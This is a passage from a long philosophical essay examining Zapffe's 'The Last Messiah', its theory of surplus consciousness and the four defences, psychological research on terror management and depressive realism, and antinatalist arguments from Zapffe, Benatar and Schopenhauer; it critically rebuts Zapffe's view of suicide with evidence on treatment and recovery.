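# Zapffe's "The Last Messiah": overdeveloped consciousness, antinatalism and human extinction

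## The 1933 essay and its claim about human consciousness

*The Last Messiah* (in Norwegian, *Den sidste Messias*) is a short essay by the Norwegian philosopher Peter Wessel Zapffe, published in 1933 in number 9 of the journal *Janus*. Zapffe argues that evolution gave humans more awareness than they can bear, that they go on living only because they suppress most of it, and that the solution is to stop having children. The essay belongs to philosophical pessimism, the view that life is on the whole very bad.

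Zapffe (1899–1990) came from Tromsø in the Norwegian Arctic. He trained as a lawyer, wrote his 1923 law examination paper in rhyming verse and practised for some years in his home town. He then left the law and returned to Oslo to study literature, beginning with Ibsen's plays. These studies led to the essay and to his doctoral dissertation, *On the Tragic*, which he published in 1941 and Ryan Showler translated into English in 2024. Zapffe was also a humorist, an early conservationist and a mountaineer. Gisle Tangenes recalls in *The View from Mount Zapffe* (2004) that he praised climbing for being "as meaningless as life itself". He married twice and chose not to have children.

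Tangenes also translated the essay. The magazine *Philosophy Now* printed his text in 2004 as the first English version, but Sigmund Kvaløy and Peter Reed had already translated the essay for Reed and Rothenberg's *Wisdom in the Open Air* (1993), an anthology on the Norwegian roots of deep ecology. Sarah Dierna's *Peter Wessel Zapffe* dates the anthology to 1992, but the library catalogue has 1993.

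### From the waterhole to the messiah

The essay has five parts. The first is a parable of less than a page, which begins, in Tangenes's translation: "One night in long bygone times, man awoke and saw himself." A woman wakes too and tells him it is time to go and kill. He takes his bow and waits at the waterhole, but when the animals come he no longer feels "the tiger's bound in his blood", only that everything alive suffers together. He brings home no prey, and by the next new moon others find him sitting dead by the water. Zapffe gives no cause of death, though the man's inability to kill suggests that he starved.

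In the second part, Zapffe explains what happened to the hunter by saying that life "had overshot its target" and armed one species too heavily. The weapon is the human mind, which he compares to a sword without a hilt, because whoever wields it must grip the blade and turn one edge on himself. Zapffe asks why humanity did not die out long ago in "great epidemics of madness". He answers in the third part that most people learn to limit what they are conscious of, and he describes four ways of doing it: isolation, anchoring, distraction and sublimation.

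In the fourth part, on history, Zapffe doubts that so-called primitive peoples ever lived in untroubled harmony, although he thinks they came somewhat closer to it. In his view, modern technology makes matters worse because it takes over tasks that used to occupy the mind, leaving "spiritual unemployment". He even calls exploring uncharted land by aeroplane a crime against the common stock of experience. He sees communism and psychoanalysis as attempts to make people fit for life again by containing their excess of thought, communism through violence and psychoanalysis through guile. He expects neither to bring lasting peace.

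In the last part, the messiah arrives after crowds have killed many earlier saviours. He is a man who has dared to think the idea of doom through to its end, and "whose pain is the Earth's collective pain". He tells his hearers that life on Earth is a backwater, that the sign of doom is on their brows, and that they have only one redemption: "Know yourselves – be infertile and let the earth be silent after ye." The crowd, led by the midwives and the makers of babies' dummies, falls on him and buries him "in their fingernails". Zapffe ends by calling him a descendant of the archer at the waterhole.

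Much of this reworks older stories. The man who has eaten from the Tree of Knowledge and lost Paradise comes from Genesis, and the messiah's command reverses that book's blessing, "be fruitful, and multiply". Tangenes also finds an allusion to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which a prisoner climbs out into the light and would risk death if he went back to tell the others. Zapffe mentions no cave, but his story follows a similar sequence, in which a man goes out and sees how things are, and his heir dies for reporting it. Tangenes takes Nietzsche to be the model of someone who saw too much to stay sane. Zapffe also borrows the German word *Bejahung*, the affirmation of life, which readers of Nietzsche would have recognised.

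The essay's ending has a precedent in "The Last Suicide", a story in Vladimir Odoyevsky's *Russian Nights* from the 1840s. In the story, a "Messiah of despair" appears before humanity, and his hearers accept his message and blow up the Earth. Zapffe's messiah, by contrast, convinces nobody. Nothing in the essay shows that Zapffe knew Odoyevsky's story.

### What the surplus consists of

Zapffe does not define the "damaging surplus of consciousness" he writes of, but his description of the hunter's awakening makes the meaning fairly clear. He grants that animals suffer and that the beast knew fear "in thunderstorms and on the lion's claw". In his account, however, an animal's suffering goes no further than itself, whereas human suffering leads to fear of the world and despair of life. The surplus therefore does not include the bare capacity for pain and pleasure.

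People can also reflect, so the hunter can look at himself as one object among others. He holds up his hand, sees five branches and wonders what that number has to do with his soul. He thinks of yesterday's meal, which ran about the day before, and cannot tell where the animal stops and he begins. He can foresee his own death, which Zapffe likens to a waterfall that a child hears from the moment it sets out on the river, and beyond it the same births and deaths repeating without end. He feels compassion for the suffering of billions he will never meet, including the dead of past millennia. He also demands justice, which Zapffe calls his "profoundest ordering principle", but the world does not meet this demand.

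When nothing restrains these abilities, a person falls into what Zapffe calls "cosmic panic", a dread of existence itself rather than of any particular danger. Even death offers no prospect of relief, because the person imagines further horrors beyond it. Zapffe considers this feeling "pivotal to every human mind", though he concedes later in the essay that pure cases are "presumably rare", since people protect themselves against it almost constantly.

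In *On the Tragic*, Zapffe treats life as "a tension between task and ability", which lets him measure surplus ability against the tasks an organism faces. Ole Johnny Yttri's master's thesis, *Peter Wessel Zapffes evolusjonære eksistensialisme* (2017), sets out the three cases. An under-equipped organism lacks the abilities its tasks require, and it dies. An adequately equipped organism has the abilities it needs in its surroundings, as the sea eagle has the eyes and wings for its kind of hunting. An over-equipped organism looks for a use for its extra abilities and finds none. Zapffe places human beings in this last group because, once they have fed and protected themselves and reproduced, they have no further natural tasks, and most of their mental powers are still idle.

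Zapffe adds that people are "unfixed" because the hand does not commit them to one way of life, as a hoof or a fin commits an animal. They therefore have to decide, in doubt, much that an animal does on impulse. On this account, the surplus is a mismatch between a mind and its surroundings, and an equally powerful mind in a richer world might have no surplus.

An obvious reply is that people invent tasks for themselves, such as painting, climbing mountains or binding books. Zapffe counts such pursuits as surrogates, and Yttri asks whether a task is a surrogate merely because someone made it up. He answers on Zapffe's behalf that painting or climbing doesn't satisfy the further wish for life as a whole to have a point.

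### The need for meaning and justice

That wish is a metaphysical interest, the last of the four kinds of interest that Zapffe distinguishes in *On the Tragic*. Biological interests concern food and survival, social interests concern relations with other people, autotelic interests concern whatever people do for its own sake, and metaphysical interests concern meaning and justice. Roe Fremstedal, in *Meaning of Life* (2013), gives Zapffe's example of wine, which can serve all four. It provides drink and nourishment, it has a place at dinners and gatherings, and it tastes good or intoxicates. For a Christian at the Eucharist, it is also part of an order that gives everything else its meaning. In Dierna's reading of Zapffe, other animals share the first three interests, and the human tragedy lies in the fourth. Consciousness is a useful organ, but it becomes a torment because it keeps people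 aware that the world does not meet their metaphysical need.

Fremstedal reconstructs Zapffe's argument that the need must go unmet roughly as follows. People do most things for the sake of something else. They get up to go to work, and they work to support a family. These chains of reasons have to end somewhere, and Zapffe thinks that only a meaning for life as a whole can justify them. Because people are aware of death, they see that life is a limited whole and ask what it is for. Zapffe rejects the answer that people live for the sake of living because he wants a justification from outside life. He would accept only a "moral world order" in which everything has a plan and a meaning and every person could judge the distribution of suffering to be just. One clear case of injustice proves that no such order exists. Later progress cannot make up for that injustice, since it comes too late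 for those who have already suffered.

The step from the chains to the whole is weak, because chains of reasons can end in many different places. They can end in what Zapffe calls autotelic interests, which are pursued for their own sake. Someone who works to pay for her climbing, and climbs because she loves it, has reached the end of a chain without any theory of the universe. Zapffe replies that such pleasures are temporary and depend on circumstances. That is true, but it shows that they are fragile, which is a weaker criticism than calling them pointless.

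Fremstedal raises two other objections. The first is that Zapffe wants thinking to stay close to experience, yet demands a source of meaning outside existence, which nobody could experience in any world. His own premises make this demand impossible to satisfy, so it makes little sense to blame the Earth for not meeting it. The second, taken from Kant, is that if virtue always led to happiness and everyone knew it, people would do right for the reward, and morality would be reduced to prudence. The perfect justice Zapffe asks for would then destroy the good will it was meant to reward.

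Both objections damage Zapffe's theory more than his observation. A person can suffer from a need that makes no sense, and showing him the confusion may not relieve him. The Kantian argument also covers less than it seems to. Fremstedal notes that it leaves open how much unhappiness must be possible for virtue to exist, and it is hard to see why morality should require infants to die in pain, for example. Someone could drop the demand for a perfect order and still find the actual one intolerable. But it no longer follows that every human life fails simply because the perfect order is missing.

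### The giant deer

Zapffe saw the human condition as a tragedy in the strict sense of ruin that comes from greatness. In Aristotle's account, a good man falls through an error of judgement. Tangenes explains that in what Zapffe calls an objectively tragic course, the victim need not have made an error. Either the victim's excellence itself causes the disaster, or a single cause, such as an illness, produces both. In the human case, the excellence is honesty combined with the wish for a just and meaningful world. People who have only the wish may sacrifice themselves for it and become heroes, but those who are also honest see that the sacrifice will change nothing.

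Zapffe draws a parallel with the giant deer, often called the Irish elk (*Cervus giganteus* in the essay, now *Megaloceros giganteus*). He writes that certain deer of the distant past are thought to have "succumbed as they acquired overly-heavy horns". Mutations occur without regard to the animal's surroundings. He then likens the mind in depression to such an antler, which in all its splendour pins its bearer to the ground.

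The theory that the giant deer died out because its antlers grew too heavy has not held up. Trine Riel, in the introduction to her translation of *The Last Messiah*, describes it as something people thought "at one time". The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould measured antlers and skulls for a 1974 paper and found that larger animals had disproportionately larger antlers, in a regular relation that held across the species. He argued that the antlers served for display among rival males. In 2004 Anthony Stuart, Adrian Lister and colleagues reported radiocarbon dates showing that the deer survived in western Siberia until about 7,700 years ago, well after the end of the last ice age, so its antlers had not prevented it from living through that upheaval.

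A more modest version of the claim may still be true. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), David Klotz suggests, without citing a study, that the burden of growing and carrying such antlers may have left the deer less able to adapt when conditions changed. If he is right, the antlers were one burden among several, and their benefits had outweighed that burden for a very long time. Zapffe's remark about blind mutation also leaves out selection. Mutations arise whether or not they are useful, but one that killed most of its bearers before they could breed would not have spread through the species.

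### Survival and pain

The image of the deer also joins the claim that the surplus of consciousness threatens the survival of the human species with the claim that it makes human life painful. These claims need separate treatment, but the image does not distinguish them, because an antler that pins an animal to the ground both hurts and kills it. The parable of the hunter at the waterhole does not distinguish them either, because he suffers and dies in the same few lines.

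As a forecast, the claim about survival has failed. Klotz estimates that there were perhaps a few hundred thousand humans 70,000 years ago and that there are over eight billion today. There were about two billion when the essay appeared. A species that spent all its energy enduring its own thoughts would not have multiplied like this.

Zapffe's considered claim is more conditional than that forecast. He thought people would perish if they had to see their situation unprotected. He wrote that humanity seems destined to perish "in so far as" dread takes up all of a person's attention, and then explained why it usually does not. He also expected the population to keep rising, and people's protection against dread to become more brutal as it did. Population growth therefore neither refutes nor supports his claim, which risks becoming immune to evidence if its supporters credit every year of survival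 to these defences. Tangenes writes that our brains have evolved the defences. If so, they belong to human nature as much as foresight does, and humans are more like a deer whose neck is strong enough for its antlers.

In his 1983 preface to *On the Tragic*, Zapffe admitted that events had departed from his forecasts in one respect. The link between greatness and downfall had appeared more in technology than in the inner life, and he now expected a technical catastrophe. This mechanism differs from the one in the 1933 essay and has a stronger case. Klotz points out that *Homo sapiens* has existed for some 300,000 years, against more than 450 million for horseshoe crabs, and within the last century has acquired several means of destroying itself, including nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics. He also cites evidence that mammals with larger brains run a higher risk of extinction because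 they carry their young longer, wean them later and have smaller litters. Klotz thinks the human record is too short for a verdict, and his evidence concerns the effects of intelligence on a species through its tools and slow reproduction, not through the cosmic panic Zapffe described.

None of this affects the claim about pain. Natural selection can favour an ability that torments its owner if the ability helps the owner leave descendants. The foresight that leads a farmer to store grain for the winter also makes him aware that he will die. If Zapffe is right about the torment, a growing population only means that more people suffer it.

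It is harder to establish whether Zapffe is right, because he relies on images and introspection and allows that most people do not feel the panic most of the time. He accounts for their calm by reversing the usual view of mental illness. In depression, he writes, it is often not the soul that is sick, "but its protection failing". If that is correct, depressed people see the human situation as it is, and everyone else stays calm by hiding it from themselves. But if depression distorts judgement, the panic is evidence about depression and only weak evidence about life in general. Zapffe therefore needs to show that ordinary contentment is a defence, which he tries to do in the longest part of the essay.

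## Four ways of keeping awareness within bounds

Zapffe thinks people avoid madness through four defences, which can occur in any combination: isolation, anchoring, distraction and sublimation. If the giant deer had broken off the outer points of its antlers from time to time, he suggests, it might have survived a while longer, but it would have been in constant pain and lost what made it a giant deer. He calls the human equivalent repression, and he thinks it underlies everything people regard as normal life.

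### Isolation

Isolation is the "dismissal from consciousness of all disturbing and destructive thought and feeling". Zapffe's example is the physician who protects himself by seeing only the technical side of his work. This detachment is useful, since a surgeon who kept thinking about the patient's children might operate worse. But it can also make people callous, as with Zapffe's example of medical students who play football with the heads of corpses.

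Isolation needs other people's cooperation. Adults hide the worst from children to avoid terrifying them with the life they have just begun, and children learn not to bother adults with sex, the toilet or death. Adults protect one another through tact. Zapffe sees this mechanism openly displayed when the police lead away a man who is weeping in the street. He thinks newspapers help too, by always finding a reassuring reason for a suicide, such as a fall in the price of wheat. He doesn't explain how isolation fails, but the weeping man suggests that it can fail when one person breaks a silence that everyone else is keeping.

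### Anchoring and the firmaments

Anchoring means fixing points within consciousness or building walls around it. It begins with parents, home and the street, which a small child takes for granted. Zapffe calls this perhaps the happiest protection anyone ever has. Later the child discovers that these fixed points are as arbitrary and temporary as any others. After some confusion and anxiety, it finds a replacement, such as "In Autumn, I will attend middle school." If no replacement holds, the crisis may be fatal, or the person may cling to values that no longer work and hide their failure from himself and everyone else. Zapffe calls this clinging an "anchoring spasm" and blames it for restlessness, overcompensation and feelings of inferiority. In his view, a psychoanalyst who treats these complaints is helping the patient find a new anchor.

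Adults often choose their anchors deliberately. They adopt a goal or, like a playboy Zapffe quotes, marry so that the constraints will follow automatically. People admire and draw strength from a man who sacrifices himself for his firm or his cause. Zapffe compares such men with Hjalmar Ekdal and Molvik in Ibsen's play *The Wild Duck*, who live on illusions about themselves. He finds no difference between the two kinds of anchoring, except that Ekdal and Molvik produce nothing of economic value.

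Zapffe describes a culture as a system of anchorings built on "firmaments", its basic ideas. He lists God, the Church, the State, morality, fate, the law of life, the people and the future. Most people make do with the firmaments they inherit. A firmament can support a culture as long as people either don't see through it or see through it but think it necessary. That is how he explains atheists who support religious teaching in schools. The closer a belief is to a firmament, the more dangerous it is to challenge, and societies protect such beliefs with criminal law and censorship.

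Everyday disappointments do little harm because the firmaments, the systems of belief people share, remain intact. When one collapses, as in a reformation or a revolution, many people lose their anchors at once and each has to find new ones alone. More of them fail, which leads to depression, excess and suicide. Zapffe's examples are German officers after the war and Chinese students after the revolution. He thought that criticism had undermined every inherited system by his own time.

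The examples are weak evidence, because a defeated officer had lost his career and rank as well as his faith in the state. Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, reported in *Suicide* (1897) that suicides in France fell during the revolutions of the nineteenth century, and he attributed this to the common purpose that upheaval creates. Zapffe writes about the aftermath, so both men may be right, but a revolution evidently creates anchors as well as destroying them. Zapffe partly allows for this when he writes that people resent their anchors for limiting their freedom and enjoy burying an expired value together. Someone who has discarded every anchor he is aware of then calls himself liberated, although the unconscious ones remain.

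### Distraction

Distraction keeps attention within safe limits "by constantly enthralling it with impressions". Zapffe starts with children, who can't stand themselves when they have nothing to do. Their nurses distract them by pointing out a dog or some men painting the palace. He considers distraction high society's way of life and compares it to an aircraft, which is heavy and stays up only while it keeps moving. The pilot may grow drowsy and comfortable out of habit, but if the engine fails, the crisis is immediate. When people run out of distractions, the result ranges from mild indifference to fatal depression. Zapffe therefore counts the loss of distraction among the worst evils of imprisonment.

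Some people are not satisfied by variety alone and need to feel that they are getting somewhere. They gather knowledge or make a career, but whenever they reach a goal they start to yearn for another. Zapffe says they value how fast they are rising, not how high they are, so promotion from private to corporal may mean more to a man than promotion from colonel to general. If Zapffe is right, no amount of progress can make people lastingly content.

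In the same passage Zapffe writes that women prefer distraction because they are "in general less cognition-prone" and therefore more secure in life than men. He offers no evidence. Anna Smajdor, in *The End of Human Reproduction?* (2024), replies that women have always been capable of pessimism and despair, but for most of history they had little education, leisure for reflection or access to public life. She asks who would have listened to them. Zapffe may have mistaken women's silence for security. His remark also fits badly with his theory, since a person who is less aware of the horror should need less distraction from it.

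### Sublimation

Isolation, anchoring and distraction all keep attention away from painful thoughts. In sublimation the pain stays in view, and someone with artistic or stylistic gifts creates something from it by drawing on its dramatic, heroic, lyrical or even comic side. Zapffe therefore calls this transformation rather than repression.

Zapffe thinks sublimation is the rarest of the four defences. It seldom works on its own, because nobody can make use of pain that fills the whole mind. Zapffe compares this to a mountaineer, who cannot enjoy the view into an abyss while choking with vertigo and enjoys it only after more or less mastering the feeling. Similarly, the writer of a tragedy has to step outside the feeling of tragedy, and to that extent betray it, before he can give it a form. He may then start watching himself with irony, and watching himself watch, until he is going round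 in circles.

He also applies the analysis to himself, calling his essay "a typical attempt at sublimation" whose author "does not suffer, he is filling pages". This causes him a difficulty, because he kept the human situation in mind long enough to describe it at length, apparently without panic. Zapffe could answer that he had blunted the feeling beforehand, like the mountaineer, but he would then need evidence of the blunting other than the absence of panic.

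### The devoted parent

Many of the things people care about most serve as several defences at once. For a mother whose life centres on her small son, he is an anchor because he gives her days an order and ties her to a future beyond her own death. Caring for him is also a distraction, since the cooking, the washing and the broken nights leave her little time to brood. Cameron Hendy's *Zapffe For A New Political Age* says raising children is probably "the ultimate distraction" from existential reflection. The mother uses isolation when she keeps death out of her conversations with the boy, and sublimation if she turns her fear of losing him into a song.

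Smajdor adds that societies protect this anchor with others, by presenting pregnancy as natural, beautiful and fulfilling. This protection is not working very well. She cites a 2024 forecast in *The Lancet* that more than three-quarters of countries will have fertility below replacement level by 2050, and notes that women with more education tend to have fewer children. Education and equality between the sexes are also anchors in Zapffe's sense, so one set of anchors undermines another.

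Smajdor uses this to draw her own version of the comparison with the giant deer. Human babies have large heads and women have narrow pelvises, which makes birth unusually dangerous, so a woman who knows the risks and can avoid pregnancy needs a reason to accept them. Smajdor doubts that a drive to pass on one's genes is that reason. A laboratory could preserve someone's genome far more faithfully than a child does, yet she expects few people to want that instead. Consciousness may therefore threaten the species by letting women weigh the risks and choose, even if they feel no cosmic panic. If she is right, falling birth rates are no evidence for Zapffe's account of dread and defence.

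The mother poses a harder problem for Zapffe, because his theory can accommodate her whatever she feels. He can say that her defences are working if she is calm and have failed if she panics. Even if she spoke freely about death, including her son's, and remained content, he could credit an anchor she is unaware of. Smajdor makes a similar complaint about suicide. Far fewer people kill themselves than the theory might lead one to expect, but Zapffe can always reply that people are very good at deceiving themselves.

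A theory that fits every life gives no reason to think that contentment hides dread. Its supporters could make it testable by saying in advance what a life without defences would look like. People who meditate on death seem promising examples of such a life. *Contemplative Practice and Responses to Mortality Salience*, a study of long-term Sufi meditators, cites research linking awareness of death to a greater sense of meaning. But Sufis believe in God, the first firmament on Zapffe's list. A better counterexample would be someone with no such faith and not much to do, who thought often about death and injustice and stayed content for years. If Zapffe's supporters would call even that person anchored, no contented life could count as evidence against the theory.

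### Reminders of death in the laboratory

Psychologists have tested a narrower idea that resembles anchoring. According to terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg and colleagues proposed in 1986, people control their fear of death by believing in their culture's values and in their own worth by those standards. They should therefore hold those values more strongly after a reminder of death. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, describe the standard experiment. One group writes about their own death and another about something neutral, such as watching television. After a short unrelated task, everyone rates an essay for or against their country. The theory predicts that the people who wrote about death will favour the patriotic side more.

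For two decades the results looked strong. In 2010 Brian Burke and colleagues pooled 277 experiments and found a moderate average effect of r = 0.35, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. But journals are more likely to publish positive results, and a small study usually reaches statistical significance only if it overestimates the effect.

*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022) repeated a well-known experiment from 1994 in 17 American laboratories, with 1,550 participants after exclusions. Some laboratories used a protocol that the original researchers had advised on, and others designed their own. Neither approach reproduced the finding, and the overall difference between the groups was 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17).

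Armand Chatard and two colleagues, one of them a founder of the theory, objected that the project's plan had required at least 40 participants per group in each laboratory. When they kept only the laboratories that met this requirement, they found a significant effect. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, then reanalysed the data under 45 combinations of exclusion rules, using a method that can distinguish evidence against an effect from a lack of evidence for one. Most of their analyses gave evidence against the effect.

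The most recent review, *Managing the terror of publication bias* (Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025), is less negative. It assessed up to 825 studies and concluded that some had detected a real effect, although most were too small and many individual results may be spurious. It advises researchers to expect an effect of r = 0.18, about half of what Burke found. *R.I.P Terror Management* (Replication Index, 2025) criticises the review and argues that even this is generous. It calculates that, apart from 15 unusually strong results, nearly all the significant ones could be false positives. Both agree that a typical published study in this field would be unlikely to get the same result if repeated.

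One step in the theory has held up better. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested whether writing about death brings death to mind. At 22 laboratories in 11 countries, 3,447 students wrote about either their own death or dental pain. Some then completed word fragments, six of which could become death-related words. For example, "coff" could become "coffin" or "coffee". Those who had written about death produced 0.17 more death-related words on average, a small but statistically reliable difference.

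The timing of the effect bears on isolation. Terror management researchers had often found changes in people's attitudes only after a delay. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption*, a commentary on the experiment, recounts their after-the-fact explanation that people at first push away thoughts of death, which then return. Rife and colleagues instead found that thoughts of death came to mind most easily immediately after the writing, and less easily once participants had read an article about a renovated hotel. Zapffe might call the article a distraction, but the experiment does not show that thoughts of death fade differently from other thoughts.

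This research tests only part of Zapffe's scheme. The experimenters reminded people of death, but the panic he describes also arises from injustice, meaninglessness and the suffering of others. They measured attachment to a nation or a worldview, which is one kind of anchor, and did not study sublimation. The failed replications do not refute Zapffe, since a few minutes of writing would hardly remove defences that people have built since childhood. But they do mean that his supporters can no longer cite hundreds of experiments as confirmation.

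### Depression and accuracy

Zapffe complains that psychiatrists equate what is healthy with what is highest in a person. He thinks depression and fear of life are often "messages from a deeper, more immediate sense of life", and that some people reject their defences because they rightly feel that these betray their own potential. If depression improves a person's view of things, depressed people might also judge more accurately on questions where researchers can check the answer, so studies of their judgement offer another way to test Zapffe.

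In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson gave 288 students, half of them depressed, a button that might or might not control a light. The depressed students judged their influence fairly well, while the others tended to overestimate it. This seemed to support the idea that depressed people see reality more accurately, which became known as depressive realism. *Moderately more than you wanted to know: depressive realism*, an essay on LessWrong, reviews later research. In 2012 Michael Moore and David Fresco combined 75 studies with 7,305 participants and found only a tiny difference (d = −0.07). Both groups were too optimistic on average, the depressed somewhat less so, and the effect was even smaller in studies with an objective standard of accuracy. In another study, depressed people made worse forecasts of the 2010 football World Cup because they paid too little attention to how often such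 outcomes usually occur.

Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, repeated the button task with 246 online workers and 134 students. In each of 40 rounds, participants chose whether to press a button that gave some of them partial control and others none. They found no evidence that depressed people were less prone to an illusion of control or to overconfidence about a test. According to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, the more depressed online workers even overestimated their control, though anxiety may have been the cause.

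*Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* offers another explanation for the 1979 result. Depressed participants press the button less often, so they see fewer coincidences between a press and the light. They avoid the illusion of control because they do less, not because they see more clearly.

A depressed person could misjudge a light in an experiment and still be right about the universe, which no experiment can check. But the research removes the general presumption that depressed people see more clearly, which would have given their despair some authority. It leaves room for the milder claim that a little unwarranted hope helps people live. In *Lack of optimistic bias during social evaluation learning reflects reduced positive self-beliefs*, people who were better at learning that others liked them than that others disliked them reported fewer depressive symptoms.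 This is only a correlation, and being hopeful about other people's opinions is very different from hiding a horror of existence.

Zapffe calls suicide in a depressed state "a natural death of spiritual causes" and regards rescue as barbarity. But depression is often treatable. In 2018, Andrea Cipriani and colleagues reviewed 522 trials and found that antidepressants relieve it better than placebo, and psychotherapy helps many people too. In 2002, David Owens and colleagues reviewed follow-up studies of people who had survived self-harm and found that the great majority had not died by suicide, even after nine years or more. Rescue therefore usually saves someone from a crisis that can pass, and Zapffe was wrong to treat the wish to die as a settled judgement on life.

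## The case against having children in Zapffe, Benatar and Ligotti

The last messiah tells people to be infertile, but he never explains why having children would be wrong. Ole Martin Moen, a Norwegian philosopher, reconstructs the missing argument in *Norwegian Pessimistic Anti-Natalism*, on the Blog of the APA. On his reading, Zapffe thinks human lives contain so much suffering and so little happiness that they tend not to be worth living. Zapffe also thinks only extinction can end this suffering, because it comes from human nature and no social reform can remove it. Finally, Zapffe tacitly assumes that nobody should create a life without good reason to expect that it will be worth living.

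This is a quality-of-life argument, so it depends on how bad lives actually are. If most of them are good, it fails.

### Do people misjudge their own lives?

Most people don't describe their lives as bad. The polling company Gallup asks people around the world to rate their lives from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. In the *World Happiness Report 2025*, which averages the answers from 2022 to 2024, Finland scores 7.7, Norway 7.3 and Afghanistan 1.4. Gallup classes people as "suffering" if they rate both their present life and the life they expect in five years at 4 or below. In 2024, about 7% of adults in the median country met this definition.

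These figures count against Zapffe, although no rung of the ladder marks where a life stops being worth living. Someone at 4 may be glad to be alive. But the Afghan average suggests that Zapffe's claim could be true of some places, even judging by how people there rate their own lives.

Pessimists reply that people are poor judges of how good their lives are. The South African philosopher David Benatar, the best-known living antinatalist, makes this case in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) and defends it against critics in "Every Conceivable Harm" (2012). He argues that people remember good experiences more readily than bad ones and expect too much of the future. They also adapt to misfortune, so they rate their lives as highly as before even when their circumstances have not improved. Finally, they compare themselves with others and so overlook harms that everyone shares, such as ageing.

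Brooke Trisel objected that much of the evidence came from students, many of them American, and that Japanese participants seemed less prone to optimism. Benatar answers that researchers have also found the bias in children and mill workers, and that the Japanese studies examined only expectations about the future. Saul Smilansky pointed out that people report more happiness in countries where conditions are better, which suggests that their answers reflect real differences. Benatar replies that people everywhere could be overestimating at once. If they all overestimated by a similar amount, reported happiness would still be higher where conditions are better.

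That is a fair reply, but even if people overrate their lives, we can't conclude that their lives are bad without knowing how large the error is. Benatar's evidence mostly concerns the direction of the error. If Norwegians overrated their lives by two rungs, their corrected average would still be above 5.

Benatar also judges human lives against the best that is logically possible. By that standard, people understand little, fall ill often and die after less than a century. Trisel thinks it unreasonable to expect more than the laws of nature allow. Benatar compares his standard to marking essays out of 100, where a teacher can set one threshold for a pass and another for a first. Similarly, only a perfect life might be worth starting, while a much worse one could be worth continuing, so wanting to go on living does not prove that one's life was worth starting. But if "not worth starting"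 only means "not perfect", the claim is true of everybody and we learn little from it about how much people suffer.

Physical pain is stronger evidence for pessimism. Trisel cited a World Health Organization study in which 22% of primary care patients had suffered persistent pain in the previous year, and he stressed the 78% who had not. Benatar points out that a lifetime is much longer than a year. He also cites a report that more than 116 million people in the United States had pain lasting from weeks to years. Many of them may still be glad to be alive, but their suffering is evidence that does not depend on a hidden dread of existence.

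### When a defence works

Zapffe's own explanation for the contentment that people report is that their defences are working. A nurse might like her colleagues, sleep well and go years without thinking about death or cosmic injustice. Zapffe would say that isolation, anchoring and distraction protect her from panic. But if they do, she does not feel the panic. Moen thinks Zapffe's argument rests on the badness of suffering, and if it does, her defences have made her life better, as an anaesthetic makes an operation better.

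Benatar accepts part of this. He says people can't be mistaken about whether they are feeling pleasure now, but can be mistaken about how well their lives are going. He concedes to Smilansky that an illusion can improve a life, and denies only that it makes the life as good as it seems. So the nurse may be worse off than she thinks and still have a life worth living.

Zapffe could answer that a deceived life is bad even when it is pleasant. His giant deer could have lived longer only by giving up its "grandness of life". Many people share the underlying intuition. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and he expected most readers to refuse to spend their lives connected to it. Yet someone can prefer a real life to a simulated one without thinking the simulated one is worse than never existing. Zapffe needs that stronger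 judgement to count the nurse's life as not worth living.

He can also say that the defences let some suffering through and are exhausting to maintain. The argument then depends again on how much suffering gets through, and the nurse's own report is good evidence about that.

### What parents may risk

Moen's moral premise, that it is wrong to create lives one cannot expect to be worth living, is much less controversial than the claim that most lives are bad. Almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to knowingly create a child whose life will be utterly miserable.

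Elizabeth Harman (2009) discusses a case that the premise does not cover. If a woman with a temporary condition conceives now, her child will suffer somewhat and die at around forty. If she waits, she will have an ordinary healthy child. Most people think she should wait, although a life of forty years is likely to be well worth living. Some wrongful choices therefore create lives worth living, so the premise cannot be the whole of procreative ethics. Zapffe doesn't need it to be, because it still condemns having children whenever the prospects are as bad as he believes.

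The premise leaves room for exceptions. A couple decides about one child, whose prospects may be far better than average. Zapffe can deny them an exception only because he thinks the trouble lies in human nature, which their child will share. His moral conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on his bleak estimate of human life.

An antinatalist who does not share that estimate can appeal to risk instead. Benatar calls procreation "Russian Roulette" in which the children bear the risk. Smilansky observes that people accept serious risks all the time, and Benatar answers that they accept those risks for themselves. Parents do impose risks on children who cannot consent, for example by agreeing to surgery. But surgery usually protects a child from something worse, as Seana Shiffrin noted in 1999, and a child who has not been conceived is in no danger.

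This argument is serious and works even if most lives are good. The difficulty is deciding how much risk is too much. If any chance of serious harm is too much, no amount of likely happiness can justify having a child. Benatar directly defends a similar conclusion.

### Schopenhauer's will and Benatar's asymmetry

Arthur Schopenhauer was the most influential philosopher to question procreation before Benatar. He asked whether the human race would continue if people had children from reason alone, and thought compassion might lead them to spare the next generation "the burden of existence". Moen says Schopenhauer inspired Zapffe, but their diagnoses differ. Schopenhauer blames desire, which torments people until they satisfy it and then leaves them bored or wanting something else. He thinks a person who stopped striving could find peace. Zapffe blames the surplus of consciousness and offers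 no such release. Schopenhauer also grants that humans are capable of greater joy than animals, as well as greater sorrow, but Moen finds no such advantage in Zapffe.

Benatar's main argument would hold even if human lives were very pleasant. He compares a world in which a person exists with one in which that person never does:

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Pain** | Present: bad | Absent: good |
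| **Pleasure** | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

Philosophers call this the asymmetry argument because the two entries on the right differ. Benatar uses "good" to mean that the absence of pain is better than its presence, even if nobody is there to enjoy the absence. He uses "not bad" to mean that the absence of pleasure is no worse than its presence, unless someone is deprived of it.

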